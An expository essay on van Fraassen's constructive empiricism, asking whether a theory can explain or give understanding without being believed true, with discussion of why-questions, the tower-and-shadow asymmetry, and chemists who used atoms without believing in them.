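# Constructive empiricism: can a theory explain, and give understanding, without being believed?

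## The argument that science must aim at truth because it explains

Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, introduced constructive empiricism, a view about what science is for, in *The Scientific Image* (1980). On this view, a theory succeeds as science if it is right about everything people could observe, such as where a planet appears in the sky, what a dial reads, or what colour a solution turns. The theory may also include claims about electrons or fields, and it can be wrong about all of them and still succeed. A scientist can work with such a theory for a lifetime, and use it to explain things, without believing that electrons exist.

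The opposing view is scientific realism, which holds that science also aims at the truth about unobservable things. It was gaining ground when the book came out, and some philosophers thought opposition to it had ended with logical positivism, which had dominated the philosophy of science earlier in the century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, van Fraassen is widely credited with reviving that opposition, though he has won few converts.

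Much of the resistance to his view starts from the fact that science explains. People praise theories for their elegance, simplicity and scope and, "most of all", for being explanatory, as van Fraassen grants in the book's fourth chapter, *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*. The fifth chapter opens with an argument that turns this praise into a case for realism, and he sets himself to defeat it:

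1. Science aims at explanations.
2. Only what is true explains anything.
3. Therefore science aims at true theories.

If this argument is sound, constructive empiricism is false. Physicists explain the colours of light that hydrogen gives off by what its electron does, and nobody can see the electron. To meet the aim of science, their theory would have to be right about the electron as well as the colours.

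This argument differs from the more famous "no miracles" argument for realism, though the two are easy to confuse, and John Norton treats them as one in *Constructive Empiricism* (2023). The no-miracles argument holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not true. It infers truth as the best explanation of that success, so anyone who distrusts inferences of that kind can reject it. The argument above needs only a claim about what science aims at and a claim about what the word "explanation" means, and it makes no inference to the best explanation.

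### Three questions in one dispute

Behind those two claims lie three questions, which are often run together:

- The truth question: must a theory be true in order to explain?
- The belief question: must the person who explains or understands something by means of a theory believe that theory?
- The aim question: is explanation part of the aim of science at all?

Understanding might require a theory to be true without requiring the person who uses it to believe it. Suppose a biology student doubts, on religious grounds, that species share ancestors, but has learnt the theory of common descent so well that she can say why whales have small hip bones, work out which other animals should have similar remnants, and correct classmates who get it wrong. The theory is true and she does not believe it, yet she seems to understand why whales have hip bones. Someone might object that she only knows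 what a believer would say, but that objection concerns her lack of belief, not whether the theory is true.

In the reverse case, an eighteenth-century chemist who explained burning by the escape of a substance called phlogiston believed his theory, but it was false. This case bears on whether a theory must be true to explain, not on whether it must be believed. Whether science must aim at truth is a separate question, because someone could grant that only true theories explain but deny that physics aims to explain. Pierre Duhem, an important philosopher of physics, took that view.

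### The two definitions

Van Fraassen defines scientific realism and constructive empiricism by what each says about the aim of science and about accepting a theory. Realists hold that science aims at "a literally true story of what the world is like", and that to accept a theory is to believe it true. Constructive empiricists hold that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning right about the observable, and that the only belief involved in accepting a theory is that it is empirically adequate. Acceptance also includes a commitment to go on working and explaining with the theory.

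If explaining required truth and science aimed at explanation, the empiricist's clause about the aim of science would be false. If explaining required belief but not truth, that clause could stand, but the clause about acceptance would be hard to defend, because scientists plainly do explain things with the theories they accept.

The word "literally" in the realist's definition matters to both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two conditions that van Fraassen places on a literal reading. The theory's claims must be statements that can be true or false. And if the theory includes the claim that something exists, the reading may elaborate on what that thing is but may not remove that claim. A literal reading therefore cannot treat "there are electrons" as shorthand for a pattern of meter readings. Van Fraassen agrees with the realist about what the sentence means but denies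 that doing science well requires believing it.

Van Fraassen uses "the aim of science" to mean what counts as success in science, as distinct from what individual scientists want. He compares science with chess, where the aim is checkmate even if people play for money or fame. Similarly, a physicist may work in order to read the mind of God or to get a professorship, but neither motive determines what makes her theory a success as science.

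The philosopher Gideon Rosen objected to van Fraassen's comparison of science with chess. Chess has a rule book, but in science, Rosen argued, what counts as success must normally come from how the participants themselves understand the activity. In *Gideon Rosen on Constructive Empiricism* (1994), van Fraassen granted that chess is a poor match here and offered war instead. The military theorist Clausewitz held that war continues diplomacy by other means, and a survey of generals who sincerely said they were fighting for civilisation or glory would not refute him. Van Fraassen also proposed telling a scientist that some colleagues she admires privately care only whether their theories fit the observable facts, not whether the theories are true. He expected that she would still regard them as real scientists.

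Beebe and Dellsén surveyed working scientists in 2020, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the attitudes they found largely match the constructive empiricist's account. This gives van Fraassen only limited support, since he insists that his thesis is not sociological and that opposite results would not have refuted it.

Rowbottom, in *Aimless science*, argues that philosophers should stop talking about "the aim of science", and that "what counts as success in science" is no better. He would replace such talk with separate descriptive, evaluative, normative and definitional claims. Few realists today would define their view by an aim, according to Hricko, in *How to understand empirical adequacy as an aim of science*. Many say instead that our best theories give us knowledge of the world, including its unobservable parts. A realist of that sort doesn't need premise 1.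 She can maintain that a theory explains only if it is true, whatever science aims at, so the truth question and the belief question would remain even if philosophers stopped talking about aims.

Because the definitions concern science, they leave individuals free to believe what they like. Adapting a label from Peter Forrest, van Fraassen calls someone a scientific agnostic if she believes that the theories she accepts are empirically adequate but suspends judgement on whether they are true, and a scientific gnostic if she believes that they are true. Both are types of scientist, or of anyone who takes science seriously, whereas realists and constructive empiricists are types of philosopher. A scientific gnostic can therefore be a constructive empiricist. For example, a physicist may be quite sure that quarks exist and also hold, as a philosophical view, that nothing in physics required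 her to be sure. In van Fraassen's view, she has added a belief of her own to what the science involves, but he does not call her irrational.

### What it takes to be empirically adequate

Informally, a theory is empirically adequate if everything it says about observable things and events is true. An older phrase for this is that the theory "saves the phenomena". Something is observable, roughly, if we would perceive it with our unaided senses if it were in front of us in the right conditions, so the moons of Jupiter count and electrons do not. The definition covers all actual phenomena, past and future, including those nobody ever observes. Believing that a theory is empirically adequate therefore goes well beyond the evidence, though less far than believing that it is true.

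A theory's observable content can't be isolated by deleting every sentence that contains a technical term such as "electron", though the informal version suggests it can. The sentence "there are things that nobody can observe" contains no technical term, so it would remain. In the chapter *To Save the Phenomena*, van Fraassen calls what is left a "hobbled and hamstrung" description of the theory's whole domain, with claims about the unobservable still in it.

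Van Fraassen defines empirical adequacy through models instead of sentences. A model is one complete way the world could be according to the theory, including all its objects, observable or not, and the relations between them. To present a theory is to specify a family of such models and to identify, within each, the parts that are meant to represent what can be observed, which he calls empirical substructures. The appearances are the structures described in reports of experiments and measurements. A theory is empirically adequate if it has at least one model in which all the appearances are isomorphic to empirical substructures. Two structures are isomorphic if their elements can be paired one to one in a way that preserves the relations among them.

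In Norton's simple example, mechanics allows a body's mass to be any positive real number of kilograms, such as π. But a balance can never show π, only a ratio of whole numbers, such as 3.14 or 3.14159. The rational numbers among the model's real numbers are its empirical substructure.

Van Fraassen's own example is Newtonian mechanics. Newton held that bodies move through an absolute space, which would exist even if it were empty, and that each body has a true velocity through it. Nobody can observe that velocity, but an astronomer can observe how Mars moves relative to the Earth or the stars. Newton's models represent these apparent motions as differences between true motions, and those differences are the empirical substructures.

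The mathematics is short. Let *xᵢ(t)* be the position of body *i* in absolute space at time *t*. The motion of body *i* as seen from body *j* is then the difference *xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)*. Now give every body in the universe the same extra constant velocity *v*, so that each position becomes *xᵢ(t) + vt*. The extra terms cancel:

(*xᵢ + vt*) − (*xⱼ + vt*) = *xᵢ − xⱼ*

Accelerations do not change either, because *v* is constant. Newton's second law links forces to accelerations, and his law of gravity depends only on masses and distances, so both laws hold exactly as before. Each value of *v* therefore gives a different theory, and these theories assign the solar system different true velocities but predict all the same observations. Newton supposed that the centre of the solar system is at rest (*v* = 0). If his version is empirically adequate, so are all the others, but at most one of them is true.

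This shows that a theory can be adequate without being true, and that a person can use the whole of Newton's mechanics while staying agnostic about one of the things it says. But the example is about as favourable to van Fraassen as any he could have picked, because absolute velocity plays no part in any explanation or prediction, and physicists later reformulated mechanics without it. Realists are happy to give it up. It is much harder to say whether physics could do without electrons as easily.

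### Where the two premises come from

The idea that astronomy should save the phenomena goes back to the Greeks. According to *Saving the Phenomena and Scientific Change*, they assumed that every heavenly body moves at a uniform speed in a circle, and tried to build a geometrical model from which the motions we see follow as theorems. Because planets sometimes seem to stop and run backwards, astronomers had to combine several circles. The same article treats saving the phenomena and explaining them as one task. Later writers separated the two. The theologian Andreas Osiander added an unsigned preface to Copernicus's 1543 book, telling readers that its hypotheses need not be true or even probable, so long as the calculations agreed with observation.

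The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *To Save the Phenomena*, traced this tradition from Plato to Galileo and sided with it. His view, set out most fully in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, was that a physical theory summarises and classifies experimental laws but does not explain them. For Duhem, to explain is to show the reality beneath the appearances. He considered this a job for metaphysics and thought that physicists who attempted it would inherit the metaphysicians' disputes. Duhem thus accepted something very like premise 2 and rejected premise 1.

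Van Fraassen (2007) traces Premise 1 to Aristotle, who held that science had to show that things *must* happen as they do by deriving them from universal and necessary principles. Van Fraassen finds the same ideal in how Galileo, Descartes and Newton talked about laws of nature, even though they wrote when people were openly rejecting Aristotle.

Premise 2 got its modern form in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, the 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim that began the current debate. In their account, an explanation is an argument whose conclusion is the thing to be explained. Its premises include at least one general law, usually together with facts about the particular case, and they must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the premises. They rejected this because an account could then be a correct explanation in one decade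 and cease to be one in the next, when new evidence came in. They thought it better to say that the account had never been an explanation.

Van Fraassen shares the distaste for metaphysics of the logical positivists, the movement Hempel came out of, but he rejects their view of language. They tied the meaning of a statement to the observations that would verify it, and hoped to translate theoretical talk into observational talk or to remove it. He abandons both projects. He also rejects instrumentalism, the family of views that treat theories as tools for prediction. Some of the older versions held that theories are neither true nor false. Their defenders could easily answer the argument from explanation, since a thing that cannot be true cannot be required to be true, but they had little to say about what scientists mean when they disagree over whether a particle exists. Van Fraassen holds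 that the theory of electrons is true or false like any other statement, so he needs a different answer to the argument.

### Van Fraassen's reply

His main target is premise 2, which he thinks relies on an ambiguity. "This theory explains the tides" states only a relation between a theory and a fact. Someone who says "We have an explanation of the tides" also implies that she is prepared to endorse the theory. People use the first sentence about theories they have given up, and they must be able to use it about theories they have not yet made up their minds about. The philosopher Gilbert Harman held that a theory's explaining the facts is part of the evidence that leads scientists to accept it. If he is right, scientists must be able to see that a theory explains the facts before they believe it.

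Van Fraassen then repairs the argument on the realist's behalf. Science tries to give us explanations and warrant for saying that we have them. To have that warrant, we must be equally warranted in calling the theories we explain with true. So science tries to give us theories that we are entitled to believe. He finds this conclusion harmless if "entitled" means only that believing would not be irrational, since he never said that it was. But he rejects the middle step, which implies that someone who accepts a theory as empirically adequate without believing it is in no position to explain anything. He proposes instead that having an explanation means having an *acceptable* theory that explains.

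A realist can reject the proposal and define having an explanation so that it requires the theory to be true, or requires her to be entitled to believe it. Van Fraassen admits this, but says it would only return the two sides to their original disagreement. That seems right. The meaning of "explain" will neither establish nor refute realism. To get further, a realist has to argue that a theory's explaining the facts is a reason to believe it, in addition to its fitting them. Van Fraassen says there is no such reason. On his view, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and whatever it contains beyond correct information depends on what the person asking wants to know.

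Van Fraassen is less severe than Duhem about the aim of science. He thinks scientists are right to look for explanations, but that explanatory power is a pragmatic virtue, which gives them a reason to use or pursue a theory and no extra reason to think it true. Paul Feyerabend objected that this would make scientists lazy. If empirical adequacy were the goal, they could have stopped once they believed they had reached it, yet further searches for explanations kept producing results. Physicists pursued the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, when a thermodynamics without molecules seemed to cover the facts completely. Van Fraassen replies that these searches succeeded by producing new theories that people had more reason to believe empirically adequate, so an anti-realist would also have advised scientists to keep looking. This reply works where the search did bring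 new observable results. It is less convincing for a scientist who wanted to know what heat is and would have been disappointed to get only better predictions.

### Does understanding require truth?

In recent decades, much of the dispute has moved from explanation to understanding. Höhl, in *Scientific Understanding*, notes that philosophers paid the notion little attention until about twenty-five years ago, although scientists themselves name understanding as one of their aims. One position Höhl discusses is Kareem Khalifa's view that scientific understanding is scientific knowledge of an explanation. Philosophers call knowledge factive, meaning that it requires truth. Nobody can know that the Earth is flat, for example. If understanding is a kind of knowledge, it would seem to be factive too, and premise 2 returns with "understanding" in place of "explanation".

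There are three main positions on whether understanding requires truth. Suppose a teacher explains why a thrown ball follows roughly a parabola, but ignores air resistance. Factivists say that understanding requires truth, so whatever the pupils understand must come from the true part of the lesson, that gravity pulls the ball steadily downwards. Quasi-factivists accept that the whole lesson gives understanding, including its false assumption, but hold that a more accurate version that included air resistance would always give more. Non-factivists say that the false version sometimes gives an understanding that no more accurate version would improve, because a pupil who also has to follow the drag equations may see no better why the path curves as it does.

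The cases below test each step of the argument. A tower's shadow bears on what an explanation is, and correlated quantum particles bear on whether science must provide one. Phlogiston, Newtonian gravity and the ideal gas bear on whether an explanation must be true. The other cases concern whether chemists had to believe in atoms to use them, whether Jean Perrin's measurements made that belief compulsory, and how far belief may extend beyond what people can see or test, from microscopic organisms to galaxies no one could ever observe, string theory and theories of many universes.

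## The tower and its shadow: explanation as an answer to a question

Suppose a tower is 100 feet high and the sun stands about 53 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the tower, its shadow and the ray that grazes the top form a right-angled triangle. The length of the shadow is therefore the height of the tower divided by the tangent of the sun's angle, which is 4/3:

shadow = height ÷ tan(angle) = 100 ÷ 4/3 = 75 feet

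Most people would accept this as an explanation of why the shadow is 75 feet long. But anyone can turn the equation round and work out the height from the shadow:

height = shadow × tan(angle) = 75 × 4/3 = 100 feet

The arithmetic is just as good and the premises just as true, but hardly anyone would say the tower is 100 feet high because its shadow is 75 feet long. Van Fraassen remarks that the shadow could at most explain how somebody came to know the height.

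Philosophers call this the problem of asymmetry, and it did much to discredit Hempel's account of explanation. Hempel wanted an explanation to give good grounds for believing that the thing it explains happened. The shadow gives excellent grounds for believing that the tower is 100 feet high, but it does not explain the tower's height. In the same way, a falling barometer gives good grounds for expecting a storm but does not explain it. The same problem arises in physics, where accepted cosmology holds that light from distant galaxies shifts towards red if and only if the galaxies are moving away from us. Astronomers say that the motion explains the shift, not the reverse.

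The natural response is that towers cause shadows, not the other way round. If that is the whole answer, explanation depends on facts about what causes what, and a theory can explain only if it is right about the causes, including those nobody can observe. Van Fraassen needs a different answer, and he illustrates it with a ghost story.

### A tower built for its shadow

A traveller is having tea on the terrace of an old French nobleman, the Chevalier, when the shadow of a tower moves towards his chair. He asks why the tower must have such a long shadow. The Chevalier replies that he put the tower up in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor of his greeted Marie Antoinette. She would have been 175 years old that year, so he made it 175 feet high, and the shadow's length follows from that height, the position of the sun and the laws of optics. That night a housemaid, who afterwards fades through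 the wall, tells the traveller that the servants have a different account. The tower marks the place where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved to the point of madness. He vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high.

The Chevalier explains the shadow by the tower's height, while the housemaid explains the height by the shadow. Van Fraassen thinks that explanatory asymmetries come from what people want to know when they ask why. If he is right, a change of interests should sometimes reverse an asymmetry, and the story is meant to be an example.

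Van Fraassen finds a precedent in Aristotle, who sorted explanatory factors into four types. In van Fraassen's modern version of one of Aristotle's examples, a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. "Because the switch is closed and the current is reaching the bulb" is a cheeky answer if the father wants to know whether they are expecting company, but a sensible one if they are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit. Someone who asks about the height of a tower usually wants to know how it came to be that high, and a tower's shadow does not cause its height.

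Wesley Salmon, who defended a causal theory of explanation, objected in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989) that the Chevalier's desire for a long shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the tower's height, and he had that desire before the tower existed. Philip Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), adds that the housemaid's answer still sounds right because, by mentioning the shadow, she tells the traveller what the builder intended, which is part of the tower's causal history. Biologists do something similar when they explain a trait by its benefit to the animal, since the benefit is a clue to what natural selection favoured.

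This objection is hard to resist, and van Fraassen comes close to granting it. He writes that both answers in the story cite efficient causes, meaning things that bring something about, and that the cause in the housemaid's answer is what somebody wanted. If the tower were a natural pillar of rock, the trigonometry would be the same, but nobody would have planned the pillar, and it is hard to think of any context in which its shadow would explain its height. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, defends van Fraassen on most points but concedes that van Fraassen reinterpreted the original problem and did not solve it. The story shows that people's interests decide which part of a causal history they will accept as an answer, but not that those interests decide the direction of causation.

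### The parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen's theory does not stand or fall with the story. He holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that every why-question has three parts:

- The topic is the fact that the person is asking about.
- The contrast class is the set of alternatives she has in mind, with the topic among them.
- The relevance relation determines what sort of thing would count as a reason, such as a motive, an earlier event or a function.

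The words of a question usually give only the topic, and the listener has to gather the rest from the context. Kitcher's example is the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked him why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that that was where the money was. Both men had the same topic, that Sutton robs banks, and both were asking about motives. But they had different contrast classes:

| | Sutton's question | The priest's question |
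|---|---|---|
| Topic | Sutton robs banks | Sutton robs banks |
| Alternatives | He robs grocery stores; he robs churches | He works as a mechanic; he works as a neurosurgeon |
| Does "banks are where the money is" help? | Yes, because grocery stores and churches hold less money | No, because it gives him no reason to steal for a living instead of working |

The relevance relation can change too. Suppose someone asks van Fraassen why he got up at seven. If she wants to know what led up to it, he can say "because the milkman's clatter woke me". If she wants his motive, he has to say that he had no particular reason, and that he woke to the clatter and got up out of habit. Since a noise is not a motive, he does not put "because" in front of the clatter in the second answer.

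A full answer has the form "this rather than those, because A". Someone who gives such an answer asserts that the topic is true, the alternatives are false, and A is true. The word "because" adds that A is relevant in the way the question calls for. Van Fraassen insists that it adds nothing more, and in particular no claim about laws or necessary connections in nature.

The theory also accounts for why-questions that deserve no answer. A question arises only if the accepted background knowledge implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false. Salmon's example is "Why was Jimmy Hoffa murdered?" As far as Salmon knew, Hoffa had only disappeared, so the question did not arise. The background knowledge must also allow that a relevant reason exists. The question of why a uranium atom decayed at one moment rather than another does not arise, because according to accepted physics there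 is no reason.

The same two conditions resolve a case that troubled Hempel's account. Paresis is a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and few of them do. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis and his brothers do not, "because he had untreated syphilis" is a good answer. But if everyone at his country club has untreated syphilis, and she asks why he got paresis and the other members did not, there is no known medical answer.

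### How to tell a good answer from a bad one

An answer can be relevant and still be poor, so van Fraassen proposes three tests, though he is less confident of them than of the rest of the theory. We judge an answer by how probable A is given the background knowledge, how much A favours the topic over the alternatives, and how the answer compares with other possible answers.

A can favour the topic without making it more probable. Van Fraassen imagines a thousand possible outcomes. Before the answer, the actual outcome and nine others each have a probability of 0.099, and the remaining 990 share a probability of 0.01. After the answer, the actual outcome has a probability of 0.09 and each of the other 999 has about 0.001. The actual outcome is now slightly less probable than before, but it is far more probable than any other, whereas before nine others were equally probable.

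Van Fraassen compares answers by asking whether a rival is more probable, whether it favours the topic more strongly, and whether it makes the first answer irrelevant. He illustrates the last test with a case from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. A university admits a smaller share of the women who apply than of the men, so "because she is a woman" seems to help explain why it rejected Janet. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women more often apply to departments that reject most applicants. Once we know that Janet applied to history, her sex makes no further difference to her chances, so the department is the better answer.

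These tests have a gap. Anyone who asks why something happened already knows that it happened, so no answer can make it more probable to her. To apply the second test, she has to set aside part of what she knows. Van Fraassen admits that he can't say much about which part, and points out that his rivals can't either.

### Causes and "what would have happened"

The most ambitious part of the theory concerns causes. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson described a fatal road accident for which a doctor gives the cause as haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a faulty brake, and a town planner as tall shrubs at the corner. Van Fraassen argues that these are not pieces of a single complete explanation, because no one can hold the same factors fixed and vary them at the same time. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and says that the accident need not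 have happened if the driver could have seen round the corner, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given and says that better brakes could have prevented it. Van Fraassen adds that an all-knowing being with no particular interests would have all the information needed to answer any why-question, but would have no explanations, because no why-questions would arise for it.

Each of these people relies on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Van Fraassen argues that the truth of counterfactuals varies with the speaker. Suppose a fuse leads into a barrel of gunpowder. One person, thinking of the powder, says that if Tom lit the fuse there would be an explosion. Another, who knows that Tom is careful and would disconnect the fuse before lighting it, says there would be no explosion. They do not contradict each other, because they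 hold different things fixed. Scientific claims do not depend on the speaker, so van Fraassen concludes that science does not imply counterfactuals of this sort, and that nothing in its description of nature corresponds to them.

This is a problem for Salmon, who tried to find an objective difference between real causal processes and things like shadows. If a car scrapes a wall, the dent travels on with the car, but a shadow distorted by a wall regains its shape once it has passed. But a rocket that hits nothing carries no mark, so Salmon has to say that it would carry one if something had struck it. He admitted, to his "great regret", that he had found no way to do without counterfactuals.

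The fuse example proves less than van Fraassen needs, though. Once the two speakers say what they are holding fixed, they can agree that lighting a fuse still connected to dry powder would set off the powder, and that claim doesn't depend on who is speaking. Van Fraassen accepts that science implies a counterfactual if the theory and the stated conditions strictly entail the result, but he considers such counterfactuals useless for explanation. A realist can reply that chemists use them to explain explosions.

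### Speaking from inside a theory

On this theory, anyone who answers "because A" asserts that A is true, so the answer is false if A is false. A physicist who says that hydrogen glows red because its electrons drop from the third energy level to the second is making an assertion about electrons. Asking a question can also involve such assumptions. Someone who asks why hydrogen atoms emit photons only at certain frequencies assumes that atoms and photons exist. Van Fraassen asks whether his account will "make scientific realists of us all".

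He answers that we must distinguish what a question or an answer implies from what the speaker believes. People who accept a theory immerse themselves in it and talk as if it were true. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology* he compares this with a conversation about a Jean Renoir film. One person asks whether the man really seduced the woman, and another says no, in those days a kiss was a momentous event. Neither believes that the characters exist. Van Fraassen says he can also talk with a devotee of astrology and let astrology guide his choice of words and the conclusions he draws. In science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person shows strong acceptance of a theory by taking on the role of explainer and answering questions *ex cathedra*, with the authority of the theory behind her. Others cannot tell from her language how much of the theory she believes.

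This seems a good enough answer to the belief question. A physicist who is agnostic about electrons can teach atomic theory fluently and without deceiving anyone, as long as her students know what accepting a theory involves.

But the comparison with films is weaker than it looks. When people discuss Renoir's characters, the kiss and the reason it mattered are both part of the film. The glow of hydrogen is a real event that anyone can observe, and the physicist explains it by something she is not sure exists. Astrology is a closer match. Suppose a guest humours his host by saying that a friend's marriage failed because of Saturn. He is talking about a real event from inside a theory, and he has explained nothing. Van Fraassen can reply that astrology does not fit the observable facts and so is not an acceptable theory. But then acceptability is what qualifies a theory to explain, and a realist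 will ask why acceptability is enough without truth.

Suppose a student asks the agnostic physicist, "Is that really why it glows?" She can say yes when speaking within atomic theory, but outside it she has to say that she doesn't know, because on van Fraassen's definition her "because" answer is false if there are no electrons. She can still say that atomic theory explains the glow, and that she has an explanation in his sense, which is an acceptable theory that explains. So van Fraassen's account allows her to explain the glow without believing atomic theory, but a "because" answer is still incorrect if what follows "because" is false.

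### Explanation as a use of science

Van Fraassen thinks that explanation relates a theory, a fact and a context, and that philosophers went wrong by looking for a relation between only the first two. He concludes that explanation is "not (pure) science but an application of science". A person who explains a rise in oil prices talks about supplies, producers and consumption, and she would give the same information to anyone who asked her to describe the oil market. The information is an explanation when somebody wants it in answer to a particular question.

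Van Fraassen concludes that explanatory power is no more a special property of theories than "control power" is, though we use theories to control things too. He grants that two theories may fit exactly the same observable facts while only one answers a given why-question. But in his view a successful explanation is only a successful description, so he counts explanatory power as a practical merit and not as extra evidence of truth.

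The argument depends on what "description" means. Salmon points out that a description of some air may cover only what the senses reveal, such as warmth or haziness, or it may include the molecules and their collisions. If explanations consist of descriptive information, much of that information is about molecules. A realist can therefore agree that explaining is a use of descriptions but add that the descriptions have to be true. Cani makes a similar point with Ernest Rutherford's explanation of how atoms scatter alpha particles, which described the structure of the atom. One can treat this description as an answer to a why-question and still take it as a claim about what atoms are really like. The theory of why-questions rejects the idea that explanation is a special relation with evidential weight of its own, but it gives no reason to doubt the answers' claims about atoms. Perrin's measurements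 raise the question of whether a theory's success in explaining can nonetheless justify belief.

### The planets at Kennedy's birth

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, attacked the relevance relation. Van Fraassen's formal definition puts no limits on it, and in logic a relation is simply a set of pairs, so anyone can make one up. Kitcher later gave a short proof of what follows. Take any two truths, A and B. Let the topic be B and let the contrast class X contain only B and its denial. Then define a relevance relation R that holds between A and this topic with this contrast class, and between nothing else:

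X = {B, not-B}, R = {⟨A, ⟨B, X⟩⟩}

As long as the background knowledge includes B and does not rule out A, the question arises, and its only direct answer is "because A". So any truth can explain any other. For example, if A is "Paris is in France" and B is "the tower is 100 feet high", then the tower is 100 feet high because Paris is in France.

Their more vivid example is the question why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on some other day, with "astral influence" as the relevance relation. The answer is a true description of the positions of the planets and stars when he was born. In his 1989 book, Salmon applied van Fraassen's tests to this answer and gave it the highest marks on each. Astronomical records make the description practically certain. The astrologer's theory implies the date of death, so the answer strongly favours the topic. No rival answer can do better,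 because according to astrology nothing matters more than the sky at one's birth.

Salmon grades the astrologer's answer generously on the second test. He takes the probabilities from the astrologer's theory, whereas van Fraassen tells us to use the background knowledge accepted in the context. If we use ours, the positions of the planets at Kennedy's birth make no day more likely than another. But the formal point remains, because the definition does admit the made-up relation.

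Van Fraassen's defenders reply that he did set a limit, in his prose rather than in his definition. He wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that context determines only which of the scientifically relevant factors count. Alan Richardson argued in *Explanation* (1995) that this "disallows Kitcher and Salmon's silly relations" (quoted by Cani). Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, make the same point about the Kennedy example. Astrology is not accepted science, so the right response is to reject the question rather than grade answers to it.

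They also describe a case in which someone is wrong to reject a question. A researcher asks whether smoking histories explain why one patient in a group, rather than any of the others, developed lung cancer. A colleague rejects the question because his tarot reader told him that smoking is irrelevant. He would be entitled to reject it only if he justifiably held a scientific theory on which smoking makes no difference.

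The reply succeeds as a reading of van Fraassen, but it amends his theory. His formal conditions for when a question arises do not include accepted science as a limit on relevance, and Lloyd and Anderson concede that a question may meet those conditions even if science should not answer it. The amendment also raises the dilemma that Kitcher and Salmon had posed. If nothing limits relevance, anything explains anything, but if something does, explaining seems to be an objective merit of theories beyond fitting the phenomena, which van Fraassen denies.

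Lloyd and Anderson think he can escape it. They argue that scientists can consult only their accepted theories to decide what is relevant, and that a realist is in the same position. A stronger kind of objectivity would not change which questions scientists reject or which answers they prefer. By the stronger test in Franklin-Hall's *The Meta-Explanatory Question*, a standard for explanations is fully objective only if its content does not refer to our knowledge or interests and its authority does not come from them. "Cite what your accepted theories count as relevant" fails the first condition, because the standard changes when people accept different theories. Cani accepts the consequence that astral influence could be a relevant factor in a community with an accepted astrology. Van Fraassen need not be so tolerant, since he can say that their astrology would soon clash with observed dates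 of death. But if it never did, he would have to allow that the stars explained the deaths, whereas a realist would say that they did so only if they really had that influence.

So accepted science can rule out the planets as an explanation of when someone dies, because they make no difference to the probability of the date, and it can do this without giving realists the objectivity they want. It has more trouble ruling out the shadow as an explanation of the tower's height. The shadow bears on the height exactly as much as the height bears on the shadow, because if A makes B more likely, B makes A more likely. Experiments might show which explains which, since building the tower higher lengthens the shadow, while shining a lamp on the shadow leaves the tower as it was. A constructive empiricist can accept those observations, but nobody can carry out the corresponding experiment on a galaxy.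 Saying what would happen if someone did requires a counterfactual of the sort that van Fraassen excluded from science.

Kitcher warns that appealing to causes has problems too. Empiricists since David Hume have doubted that we can observe causal connections, and anyone who relies on them must say how we know about them. Some explanatory asymmetries also seem not to involve causes. Mathematicians may derive a theorem from axioms and the axioms from the theorem, yet regard only one of the proofs as explanatory. This helps van Fraassen somewhat, but he must still say that the motion of the galaxies explains their red shift, and not the reverse, because of what astronomers want to know.

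## Chemists who used atoms without believing in them

Some nineteenth-century chemists were close to real-life versions of the imaginary physicist who explains the glow of hydrogen while staying agnostic about electrons. They used the concept of atoms for decades without agreeing on whether atoms existed.

Atoms entered modern chemistry as an explanation of the weights in which elements combine. Carbon forms two common gases with oxygen. In one, 12 grams of carbon combine with 16 grams of oxygen, and in the other with 32 grams, twice as much. The English chemist John Dalton explained such ratios by supposing that all the atoms of an element have the same weight, and that a carbon atom joins one oxygen atom in the first gas and two in the second. Dalton believed in his atoms. He also used their weights to explain why some gases dissolve more readily than others, according to *Transforming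 Atomic Chemistry into an Experimental Science*.

Dalton's successors kept his atomic weights but disagreed about the rest of his theory. Görs (1997), in *Chemie und Atomismus im deutschsprachigen Raum (1860-1910)*, cites the historian Alan Rocke's conclusion that all chemists after Dalton were "chemical atomists". A chemical atomist believes that each element has a unit of characteristic weight that cannot be divided chemically, and that these units combine in small whole numbers, but need not believe that the units are physically real.

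Jean-Baptiste Dumas, a leading French chemist, said in his lectures of 1836 that he would strike the word "atom" from science if he could, because it went beyond experience. Merz (1906), in *The Atomic View of Nature*, recounts that Charles Gerhardt still regarded chemical formulas in 1856 as a convenient symbolism, a kind of alphabet for describing reactions. When Wilhelm Ostwald attacked atomism at a congress in Lübeck in 1895, the chemist Victor Meyer urged his colleagues to leave the existence of atoms to metaphysics and get on with tangible problems, such as measuring atomic weights.

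August Kekulé, who proposed the ring structure of benzene, wrote in 1867 that as a philosopher he did not believe that atoms actually exist, but that as a chemist he considered the assumption of atoms "absolutely necessary". He was denying only that indivisible particles exist, so he was further from constructive empiricism than the remark suggests. In the same article he said that he did believe in chemical atoms, if the term meant particles that chemical changes do not divide any further, and physicists today would agree with him on both points.

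Gerhardt is a poor match for van Fraassen's scientific agnostic for a different reason. He thought that one substance could have several formulas, depending on the reaction a chemist wanted to describe, so he did not read a formula as a claim about how atoms are arranged. That puts him closer to the older instrumentalists. Meyer, who set the question aside and went on using atomic weights, is the closest of the four to van Fraassen's agnostic.

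### Two compounds with one formula

Ordinary alcohol is a liquid that boils at 78°C, while dimethyl ether is a gas at room temperature. Yet both are 52% carbon, 13% hydrogen and 35% oxygen by weight, with the formula C₂H₆O. Chemists call such substances isomers. Combining weights cannot explain why they differ, because the weights are the same for both.

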